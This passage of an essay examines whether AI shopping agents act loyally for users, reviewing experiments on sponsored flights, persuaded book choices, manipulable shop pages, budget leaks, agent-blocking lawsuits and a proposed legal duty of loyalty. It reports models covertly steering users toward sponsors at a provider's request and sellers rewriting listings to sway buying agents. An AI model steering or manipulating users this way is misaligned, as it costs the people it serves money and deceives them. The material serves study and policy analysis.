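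- The judge could read the model's private reasoning. It found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the model had told the customer. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

All three mistakes made the models look more loyal than they were. A provider that tested its own agent and got such a result would have little reason to look for an error.

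The replication's figures for payday lenders may instead be too high. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. But the program counted any reply that contained a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count as promotion. Maier and colleagues estimated this overcount at below 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to support so low a figure.

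### Asking for the cheapest flight

Maier and colleagues then tested whether a customer could counter the hint. They added a short request to the customer's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

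The table may not account for most of the reduction, despite the paper's title. A request that left out the table and specified the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the rate to 2.4% for the open-weight models and 6.5% for the OpenAI ones. Nobody tested a request for the table alone.

Vaguer requests had less effect. When the customer asked the model to act as an independent travel adviser, the open-weight models still chose the sponsored flight 20% of the time. Instructing the model in the system prompt to act only in the customer's best interests had mixed results. It reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, but in the original study it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. The model has to decide for itself what is in the customer's "best interests", but has little to decide when asked for the "cheapest" flight.

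A user could put the same request into a standing instruction so she wouldn't have to remember it for each purchase. This should work well when the agent sees all the offers and price is most of what matters. It would work less well for home insurance, where the cheapest policy may cover the least, and it can't help if the provider has left the best offer out of the search.

### How people respond to the advice

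A recommendation can harm the user only if someone acts on it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose after talking to a model. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A program had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, but most readers did not know this. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

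Afterwards, the researchers asked readers whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The last column shows the average share of each reader's answers that were correct, counting readers who noticed nothing as zero.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
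| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random picking would give 20%, so chatting to a model made little difference by itself. Most of the increase came from instructing the model to persuade. The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may help a little, but more than half of the people who saw them still took a sponsored book. The researchers tested the last two versions in the table on different readers about two weeks after the first three, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than comparisons within each.

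The models persuaded readers largely by neglecting the other books. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, to which they often attached caveats. Caveats and thin descriptions of the alternatives predicted a reader's choice better than praise for the sponsored book did. The researchers didn't vary these tactics at random, however, so they can't show that the tactics caused the choices.

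The experiment is better evidence of the power to redirect people than of the harm to them. Because the program picked the sponsored books at random, they were no worse than the others on average. Readers could swap their book for $1, and those a model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book was only about 5 percentage points lower.

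Zac and Gal, writing in ProMarket, describe an experiment in which they gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched for themselves, and the items they bought had no better ratings. The increase was largest, at over €1 on average, with a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people toward expensive items. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, apparently because they suggested well-known brands, while Amazon's search favoured bestsellers. Nobody had told these two chatbots to promote expensive items, so the effect looks like bias rather than disloyalty. Ratings are also a rough measure of quality, so some buyers may have got a better item for the extra money.

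Tannenbaum's *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (November 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Tannenbaum examined 279 first replies that OpenAI's models gave to requests for buying advice between 2023 and 2025. None contained a phrase that would advance a sale, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In 2026, GPT-5.4 used such phrases in none of its answers to prompts that asked for a recommendation, and in 9.5% of its answers to prompts with words like "buy" or "order".

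These counts don't measure purchases, and a model can persuade without mentioning a cart. Tannenbaum's firm also has commercial ties to Javo, a rival sales agent, so it benefits if ChatGPT looks bad at selling. Still, the result is compatible with the book experiment. Nobody had told the models in Tannenbaum's data to sell, and the models that Salvi and colleagues left neutral didn't push sponsored books either.

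Tannenbaum also ran a small pilot in which a model did get that instruction. GPT-5 nano handled five invented cases twice, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a next step, such as starting a trial, in all five cases as a sales representative and in two as an assistant. It picked the right product in three of the five cases in each role. As a sales representative, it recommended a 24-month contract to a customer who thought they might outgrow an office after six months. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but an ordinary assistant's restraint seems to depend partly on its instructions, which the provider can change.

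### Pressure from sellers and web pages

Even an agent from an honest provider has to shop on pages that other companies design. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows. They randomly shuffled the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges and recorded what three models bought.

All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a user's agent could start buying different products even though neither the user nor the shop had changed anything.

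The researchers estimated the effect of badges with a model in which each product j has a score Uⱼ, and the agent picks it with probability

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ)/Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.90 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by e^1.90, or about 6.7. That raises a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to about 43% (odds of 6.7 to 9). A "Sponsored" badge lowered the same 10% chance to 7.9%.

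All three models favoured products less when the shop labelled them as sponsored, whereas most of the models on the flight booking site recommended sponsored flights. The two studies used different models, but the source of the information probably matters more. The shop's label was information about the product, while the flight site's system prompt contained a request from the company running the agent. An agent that discounts sellers' advertising may therefore still promote products when its provider asks it to.

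Outside pressure is less distinct from disloyalty when one company runs both the shop and the agent. The shop decides which product goes in the top row and which gets the "Overall Pick" badge, so the company could steer its agent by rearranging the page, without any instruction in the system prompt.

Sellers can influence agents too. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The new text made no significant difference three-quarters of the time, but the remaining effects were large, and one phone case gained 23.6 percentage points of market share.

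Some of the agents' mistakes helped no one in particular. When eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o missed the cheaper one 25% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time. Newer models made fewer such mistakes, and all of them did better when the discount was 10%. These errors therefore seem to become less common as models improve, whereas favouring a sponsor did not consistently become less common.

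More recent evidence on position is also fairly encouraging. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do and were less likely to pass over low-ranked ones. Position affected their final choice mainly when they were set to reason briefly. As with the sponsored flights, a setting the provider may choose to save money can affect what the user gets.

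Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people. Their system, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent sees it. They had 17 models choose between two products in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 1,500 of the same choices. In some trials, the page claimed that one product was, for example, a bestseller or a reviewer's top pick. Such claims made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product. The effect was 13.4 points for GPT-5 and 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4. When both products had the same price and rating, the effects on these two models rose to 53.3 and 55.9 points, respectively.

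The researchers' conclusion that agents are strongly biased is only partly fair. If two products have the same price and rating, an expert's recommendation is a sensible way to choose between them. Many models also responded far more than people did to price and ratings, but most users would want an agent to buy the cheaper of two equally rated products. GPT-4.1 Nano's behaviour is harder to defend, because it was 89 points more likely to pick a product if it had viewed it first. The response to recommendations is a problem mainly because a seller can write "best seller" on its own page at no cost, even if it is false.

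A single sentence about the user had a large effect. When the researchers told the agents that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the added lines lost nearly all their influence. When they wrote that the user was on a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price and largely ignored ratings. Users can protect themselves with such a sentence, but agents also treat a loose remark as a strict rule. If a user mentions a tight budget, for example, her agent may buy a much worse kettle to save £2.

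### What an agent gives away about its user

An agent can also cost its user money by revealing how much she would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) assigned each customer a maximum price between $50 and $500 and had a buying agent discuss headphones with a seller's agent. Some buying agents got a description of the customer that didn't mention price, for example that she was a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. Others got a budget and were told to keep it secret. Another model then tried to guess the customer's maximum price from the conversation.

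With the descriptions, the guess was on average about $100 higher when the customer's maximum was $100 higher. With a secret budget, it was only $21 higher. Removing every mention of the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcripts did little to hide the maximum, because the agent's questions still hinted at it. For example, an agent that deliberates over a $40 difference probably works for someone to whom $40 matters.

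This agent is doing its job, and its provider gains nothing from the leak. Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak. Their comparison suggests that users can reduce it by giving the agent a number and saying less about themselves, though the agent would then know less about what they want. The experiment is limited because the researchers set the maximum prices, and real shoppers may be less predictable than their descriptions. The guessing model also only estimated what the customer would pay, so the result doesn't show that a seller would succeed in charging that price.

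### Boxes that are already ticked

Some researchers have tested how agents handle defaults as part of work on dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One of the 16 patterns in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is a pre-ticked box in a subscription form that gives consent for personal data to be used for advertising. The agent avoids it only by unticking the box before it confirms. Another task counts as a success only if the agent completes every step of a cancellation and checks that the subscription is no longer active.

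These tasks separate finishing a job from serving the user. An agent that signs up for the right plan and leaves the box ticked has done what the user asked, but has also accepted a default the seller chose. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) therefore records separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it fell for the dark pattern. *SusBench* (2025) applies similar tests to agents that operate a computer as a person would. In all these tests the pressure comes from the website, so a bad result would show that the agent is susceptible to that pressure.

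An agent can see a ticked box on the page in front of it, but it won't notice an insurance policy that renews next month unless something makes it look. The experiments with flights, books and headphones all gave the model an immediate purchase to make, so they can't show what it would do about a contract nobody had mentioned. A model that always recommended the $600 flight might still let a £620 policy renew when a £480 one was available.

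## Whether competition keeps agents loyal

One answer to the risk of steering is that the market will deal with it without a special legal duty. Users can compare agents and leave one that wastes their money, so a provider that wants to keep its users has to serve them well.

The woman's agent moved her to the partner's home insurance at £510 when a rival charged £480, and the agent's provider gained £60. If the provider expects to earn another £200 from her in the coming years, steering her is profitable unless it raises the chance that she leaves by more than 30 percentage points (60/200). The threat of losing her is weak if she is unlikely to notice, finds it hard to switch agents, or never chose the agent herself.

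### Noticing a disloyal agent

She would find it hard to notice that she missed the £480 offer, and harder still if the agent had let her old policy renew. A competing provider has a reason to tell her. It could check her past purchases and point out the £30 she lost. But competitors also gain by exaggerating what they would have saved her, and she can hardly check their claims without searching the market herself.

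Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model a similar problem. A loyal agent asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. Each recommended item has a true value r to the user, between 0 and 1, but the platform can describe it as worth

A = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is 0 for an honest platform and 1 for one that calls everything perfect. With a λ of 0.5, an item worth 0.6 sounds as if it were worth 0.8. The agent learns the true value only of what the user consumes. It records how much that platform exaggerated and discounts its later claims, but it learns nothing about the others.

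If the agent keeps no such record, the platforms can all end up claiming to be perfect, because none gains by being the only one to claim less. The agent then has to pick at random. A user for whom three platforms are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.6 on average, and would have done better to stay with the first.

When an agent has records, access to more platforms can help, but the benefit may take a long time to appear. Zheng and colleagues prove that the number of purchases needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. With ten platforms, 100 purchases are enough if the agent learns as fast as the model allows and wider choice is worth 0.1 per purchase after allowing for changes in how much platforms exaggerate. Making 100 purchases would take about two years for someone who buys groceries weekly and 100 years for someone who buys home insurance annually.

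Users can benefit sooner than the paper guarantees, but their early losses can also be large. Suppose a user's old platform is worth 0.5 to her, one of 19 new ones is worth 1 and the other 18 are worth nothing, and all of them claim to be perfect. By the paper's formula, she averages at most 0.15 over her first ten purchases. In the experiments on Amazon data, keeping records corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than on their original platform.

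A person choosing between agents has less information than the agent in this model, which learns exactly how good each purchase was. The model also assumes that the agent is loyal, so it isn't evidence that competition would make agents loyal.

### Moving to another agent

Even a user who discovers the £30 loss may stay with her agent. She could copy her written standing instructions to another agent in minutes. But the new agent would lack the many things her old one may have learned from years of her purchases, and she would have to give it access to her email, bank and energy account. A right to take her data with her, such as the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act, would remove only some of these obstacles.

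The present-biased customer described earlier, who values the effort of switching at £50, keeps putting it off unless waiting costs her more than about £21 a month. A provider whose steering costs her £30 a year, or £2.50 a month, could therefore keep her for years after she finds out.

Many people may never choose an agent and instead use the default one that comes with their phone, browser or favourite shop. Web search is the closest precedent. Changing a search engine takes seconds, yet Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on browsers and phones, according to the American trial court that ruled against it in *United States v. Google* (2024). Google would hardly have paid so much if defaults made no difference, although many people who stayed may have preferred it. An agent that holds permissions and years of data is harder to replace than a search engine, so being the default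 agent could be worth even more.

### What competition can do

The case for optimism about competition is strongest when the competition is between sellers. Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Algorithmic Consumers*, argue that software that buys for people can compare more offers than they would and resist sales tricks aimed at human weaknesses. An agent with many users could also bargain for all of them at once. These gains depend on whom the software serves, and Gal and Elkin-Koren worry that a few large platforms would control it.

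Competition between providers can also limit advertising. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that decides for each question whether to include an ad in the answer. The ad earns money now but makes the user less likely to come back, while an ad-free answer makes her more likely to subscribe. Suppose an ad earns 5 cents, and an ad-free answer raises the chance of a $100 subscription by a tenth of a percentage point. The ad-free answer is worth 10 cents, so the provider leaves out the ad.

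Users leave more readily when they have good alternatives, which pushes the provider further toward ad-free answers. In the paper's simulations, heavy advertising earned more at first but shrank the user base, and removing the ads later didn't make up for the loss.

Competition has this effect only if users react to the ads and are free to switch providers. The model also implies that a provider should show more ads to people who mind them less. A hidden commission is the extreme case, since users can't react to something they don't see. Competition might therefore limit labelled ads but not steering, or even push providers from ads toward commissions.

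A user can also pay for an agent without ads, though a fee doesn't rule out commissions. As of March 2026, Zhang and colleagues described Anthropic as strictly ad-free.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) shows that ads on cheaper plans can also let a platform without competitors charge more for its ad-free plan. Suppose a keen user values the ad-free plan at £30 a month and a middle plan, priced at £8, at £18. The middle plan would leave her £10 better off, so the platform can charge her at most £20 for the ad-free one. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to £14, it would leave her only £6 better off, and the platform can charge £24 for the same ad-free service.

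In the model, people on the middle and ad-free plans lose, but some people on the plans with the most ads gain, because without ad revenue the platform would offer them nothing useful. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than no limit or a ban, since a ban also removes money that pays for the service. A competitor with a good ad-free plan would keep the price down, so these results matter most if one agent becomes the default for nearly everyone.

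### Who pays when inertia ends

If agents act loyally, firms will earn less from inertia and change their prices. The insurance model by Coen and colleagues gives an idea of who would gain. The table varies only the share of passive customers. As before, the renewal price for passive customers is £600, and the entry price is £200 if nobody is passive. Prices are above cost, and the totals cover two purchases.

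| Passive customers | Entry price | Active customer pays | Passive customer pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £20 | £40 | £620 | £330 |
| 25% | £123 | £246 | £723 | £365 |
| 10% | £172 | £343 | £772 | £386 |
| None | £200 | £400 | – | £400 |

Introductory prices rise because fewer passive customers are left to pay for the discounts. If agents cut the share of passive customers from half to a quarter, a passive customer who gets an agent pays £246 instead of £620, while someone who already switched every year pays £206 more.

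People who stay passive also lose £103 compared with before, because they still pay the full renewal price but no longer get such a cheap first year. This group would include people without an agent and people whose agent fails to act.

The rise in the average price is less certain, because the estimate for Medicare drug plans suggested a fall. Prices also don't reflect an agent's other benefits, such as the time it saves.

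Besides raising entry prices, firms could require longer contracts, charge customers for leaving, try to exploit the agents' weaknesses, or keep the agents out.

### Exploiting an agent without an agreement

An honest provider's agent can still buy badly if the shop and its sellers both profit from the agent's biases. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The agent considered quality and price, but also favoured products with a high position, a badge or a description written to appeal to it.

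In each of 20,000 rounds, the platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments instead of quality, and which products get badges. Sellers choose how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions. Both sides learn by trial and error which choices earn them the most, and they never communicate.

Affonso measures the benefit to consumers as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The average benefit fell 37%, from 0.303 in a fair market to 0.191 when both the platform and the sellers learned. It fell 27% when only the platform learned. It rose nearly 10% when only the sellers learned, because the platform still ranked by quality and the better sellers could spend more on their descriptions.

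The sellers' tactics helped consumers even when payments counted for about two-thirds of the platform's ranking, but greatly harmed them when payments counted for all of it. Affonso concludes that the ranking works like a switch, but the simulation tested no payment shares between 67% and 100%, so the harm could build up gradually in that range.

This would be hard to challenge under competition law, which usually depends on finding an agreement or understanding between firms, and these firms have neither. But the size of the harm is uncertain. The simulated agent was a formula, with biases based on earlier experiments, including the ACES mock shop. Position bias alone produced about four-fifths of the harm, and Wadi and Ma's more recent tests suggest that position affects agents' final choices less than it used to. The harm disappeared when Affonso removed the agent's biases, so better models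 could prevent much of it. The simulation also had only one platform, and an agent that could shop elsewhere might avoid a bad ranking.

### Shops that keep agents out

An agent can shop elsewhere only if other shops allow it to. Whether a shop allows agents is also a rough test of its market power. A shop with strong competitors should lose sales if it blocks agents that customers want to use, while a dominant shop can block them without losing many.

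Amazon refuses most AI shopping agents. In November 2025, it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon accused Perplexity of hiding when the assistant was shopping and of refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant from buying on Amazon while the case continued.

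An appeals court lifted that order on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of the American anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court treated the assistant as the user's tool and added that blocking it would impair consumer choice.

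The ruling is narrow, since Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent could count as entering Amazon's computers and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

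Ten days later, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

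Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is more a commercial complaint than a security one. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show users ads. Amazon's conduct gives Perplexity's claim some support, since RetailWire reports that Amazon blocked dozens of outside agents while its assistant Rufus began to show more products from other retailers.

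Both motives could be real. One way to tell them apart would be to see whether Amazon admits an agent that identifies itself and stores no passwords. Amazon says agents should be open about what they are and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so this policy gives less honest agents an advantage.

Other retailers differ in how much they let agents do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion company, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's assistant Sparky takes over the basket. Practical Ecommerce reports that eBay, like Amazon, has moved to stop independent agents from completing purchases.

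Amazon's refusal doesn't seem to have hurt it much so far. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's own website. That is consistent with market power, but some of those shoppers may have used Amazon's own assistant, and Amazon had blocked Muse only about two weeks before the article appeared. The evidence will be more informative once many people rely on outside agents and have to choose between the agent and the shop.

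## What a duty of loyalty would require

Competition may not keep agents loyal, so some researchers want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on providers. A provider would have to act in the user's interest within the task she has delegated, free of undisclosed conflicts of interest. Anyone who owes such a duty, as a doctor does to her patients, is called a fiduciary.

The duty of loyalty comes from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Riedl and Desai give the example of a client who sends a human agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, he may not charge the client $10,000 and keep the difference, even though she would get what she asked for at the price she expected.

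### How loyalty differs from obedience, skill and neutrality

The widget buyer would have obeyed his client, so loyalty requires more than obedience. Loyalty governs the choices that instructions leave open, which no client could list in advance. Agency law gives an agent implied authority to make these choices when he reasonably understands the task to require them. If his client tells him only to send a document overnight, he can choose the courier. But if she sets a limit of $100 and he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

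AI developers train models mainly to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai argue that this leaves out loyalty. In their example, a shopping agent passes over a $425 offer and picks one at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with the second seller. The agent is helpful and does no obvious harm, but it is disloyal.

A duty of loyalty does not cover competence, and fiduciaries usually owe a separate duty of care. The Canadian advisers who put their own savings into expensive funds seem to have given much of their bad advice sincerely, so a duty of loyalty alone might not have improved it. An agent ranking offers can loyally ignore the provider's commission but misjudge how much the user would save, or estimate the saving accurately but let the commission affect the ranking.

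A loyal agent takes the user's side. It favours an airline if she likes that airline, and it bargains for her. A neutral agent, by contrast, treats sellers alike, so it might choose at random between the £480 home insurance policy and the partner's at £510, which would cost her £15 more on average than choosing the cheaper one.

### Stated wishes, inferred preferences or welfare

Taking the user's side can mean doing what she has said she wants, what her behaviour suggests she wants, or what would be best for her. These usually agree, but they can conflict over something as ordinary as a forgotten gym membership.

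Suppose a woman joined a gym in January for £35 a month and told her agent she wanted to keep the membership because paying for it would make her go. She last went in April, and by the end of November she has paid £245 for seven months without a visit. She has never withdrawn that wish. Her behaviour suggests that she doesn't want the membership, but present bias makes behaviour a poor guide here. Suppose a visit takes effort she would pay £10 to avoid and brings later benefits worth £12. If her β is 0.7, she counts anything in the future at 70% of its value, so tonight the benefits seem worth only £8.40 and she stays at home. When she thinks about going next month, she discounts both the effort, to £7, and the benefits, to £8.40, so she wants to go. She may therefore sincerely want to exercise and never do it.

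What is best for her depends on whether the membership could still get her to go. The fee is the same whether or not she goes, so it can motivate her only through guilt at wasting it, and after seven months that guilt doesn't seem to be enough. But she may know something the agent doesn't, such as that an injury has just healed. A loyal agent would tell her what she has paid since April, remind her why she joined, and ask whether to cancel.

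If a user has told her agent "never bother me", it can't ask her what she wants. Suppose she wrote this after a message about a £2 price rise, and her home insurance is now about to renew at £620 when a rival offers the same cover for £480. If the agent may switch without approval, it can save her £140 without messaging her. If she has also told it not to switch without her approval, every contract will renew forever, which she probably didn't intend. Under the test of implied authority, the agent could reasonably take "never bother me" to cover only small matters and send her one message about the £140. But a provider that wants people to open its app more often could excuse almost any message this way, so the agent should make an exception only when a lot is at stake.

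Now suppose that the £480 insurer pays 20% less than it should on claims. The user has a 1 in 20 chance of making a claim in a given year, and the average claim is £4,000. Her expected loss is £40 (0.05 × £4,000 × 0.2), so on average she is still £100 better off than if she renewed at £620. But if she does make an average claim, she will be £800 short, which could put someone without savings into debt. If she has only told the agent to keep her bills down, the £480 policy fits her instruction but may not be best for her. Agency law seems to allow some judgement here. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent with a $100 limit could reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that had been unreliable.

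If the partner pays claims in full, its £510 policy costs £30 more than the cheap one but avoids an expected loss of £40, so it is £10 better on average. An honest agent could choose it, but so could an agent influenced by the £60 that the partner pays the provider. The choice is loyal only if the agent would have made it without that payment.

Each way of defining the user's interests leaves the provider some room to abuse it. Stated wishes don't cover every case, and the provider's settings fill the gaps. Inferred preferences depend on data that the provider holds and on habits that its own defaults may have created. A provider that acts on the user's welfare could overrule her and claim it was for her own good. A sensible approach is to follow what the user has said, use her behaviour to fill the gaps, and ask her when her welfare is at risk. Whatever standard applies, the provider's own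 gain should not affect the choice, and this requirement is much easier to define than the user's best interests.

### The argument for a legal duty

The case for making loyalty a legal duty has four premises: users delegate decisions to agents, they can't see how the agents make them, providers have conflicts of interest, and disclosing a conflict doesn't cure it.

The first three hold to different degrees for different agents. The vaguer the user's instruction, the more it delegates. The user can check what the agent bought but, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, she may never see the options it passed over. Some providers also have weaker conflicts of interest than others. OpenAI, for instance, initially takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. A provider without a conflict would lose little by obeying a duty of loyalty.

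The claim about disclosure needs the most support, because if disclosure worked, the law could require only a notice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins and paid them more for accuracy. Advisers with better information suggested a value, and some of them earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this conflict, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that disclosure left the advisers with more money and the estimators with less.

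*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports similar results with house prices in Pittsburgh and examines why disclosure backfires. Some advisers expected people to discount their advice and exaggerated more to compensate, though a smaller group held back. People also judged it less unethical to mislead someone after disclosing a conflict of interest.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people follow advice they distrust, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure*. In one experiment, participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the participant picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants picked it without disclosure and 81% with it, according to Loewenstein and colleagues.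 Disclosure made participants trust the advice less but feel more uncomfortable refusing it, because refusing might suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. Fewer followed the bad advice when a third party secretly told them about the conflict, when they chose in private, or when they had time to think.

Other experiments found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain isn't a neutral judge, since he ran some of the original studies, but users of AI agents will also rarely get such clear evidence of deliberate lying.

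Only some of these findings are likely to apply to agents. People probably feel less awkward about rejecting advice from software, and they can usually do so in private. Disclosure also doesn't give a model a sense of moral permission, though it might give one to the employees who write its system prompt.

But users may find it even harder to discount an agent's choice correctly. Suppose the woman learns that the insurer at £510 pays her agent's provider £60. She can't tell how much this cost her unless she also knows about the £480 offer. If the agent acts without asking, she may not read the notice until after the purchase. Labels on sponsored recommendations from AI models have also had little effect. A second opinion from an adviser without a conflict might help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that this worked only when people got both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser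 had the conflict, and could see that the advice was biased.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that a duty of loyalty is the best remedy. A ban on commissions would address the same problem and be easier to enforce. But a duty would also cover gains that nobody thought to ban. Schwab, for example, made money from its clients' cash without taking a commission on it. The drawback is that companies and users may have to wait for a court to decide what the duty means in a new case.

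### Who would owe the duty, and when

Genasci Smith and colleagues proposed such a duty for AI agents in their Stanford brief of August 2026. Both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent would owe it, so for Rowan this would mean Anthropic and Rocket Money. They doubt that courts would create the duty from existing agency law, which requires the client to control the agent's actions directly, so they want legislation. Each company would have at least four obligations:

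- It must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
- It must not steer users toward its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- It may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to other uses.
- It must get the user's active consent before certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive fields such as finance.

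The definition of loyalty needs the ban on steering because a duty that ruled out only undisclosed conflicts would let a provider disclose its deals and then steer users as much as it liked. A provider could break the rule on data without costing any user money. A lawyer who trades shares using a client's secrets breaches her duty even if the client loses nothing. Similarly, a shopping agent's provider would breach its duty if it studied what users buy from its competitors without the users' consent.

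The consent rule could work against people who don't answer messages. Switching insurers might require consent, but the old policy can renew without the agent doing anything, so a user who ignores the agent's request stays with her current insurer. The ban on steering might cover an agent that lets a policy renew because the current insurer pays the agent's provider. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that never looked for a better policy, which would be a failure of care rather than loyalty.

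The proposed duty is also narrow. It would apply only when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from the American pension law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They would start with regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. Robinhood's trading agents would probably be among the first covered. Amazon's shopping agent probably wouldn't, although the brief presents it as a clear example of the problem.

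Riedl and Desai put more emphasis on training. They want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law, and they argue that good industry practice can reduce regulation and liability. For example, eBay spent almost $20 million a year on an anti-counterfeiting system that no law required, and this helped it defeat a lawsuit by the jeweller Tiffany. Training alone can't make an agent loyal, however, because the provider also chooses which suppliers the agent searches.

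*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) bases the duty on how companies present their chatbots. A company that designs a chatbot to seem like a trusted adviser should take on an adviser's responsibilities, including care for the user's wellbeing. This duty would cover a chatbot that only gives advice, but perhaps not a program that switches energy tariffs without chatting with the user. The Stanford proposal would cover the tariff-switching program, but perhaps not the chatbot. Delegated authority seems the better test for consumer agents, because a program can waste a user's money whether or not it seems friendly.

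Erickson also addresses the worry that a fiduciary agent would be overbearing. Erickson's agent would refuse to give advice on self-harm but could still provide information about vaping, perhaps with a warning. Erickson wants it to be an adviser and not a moral authority, but does not say exactly which harms it should prevent.

### Objections to the duty

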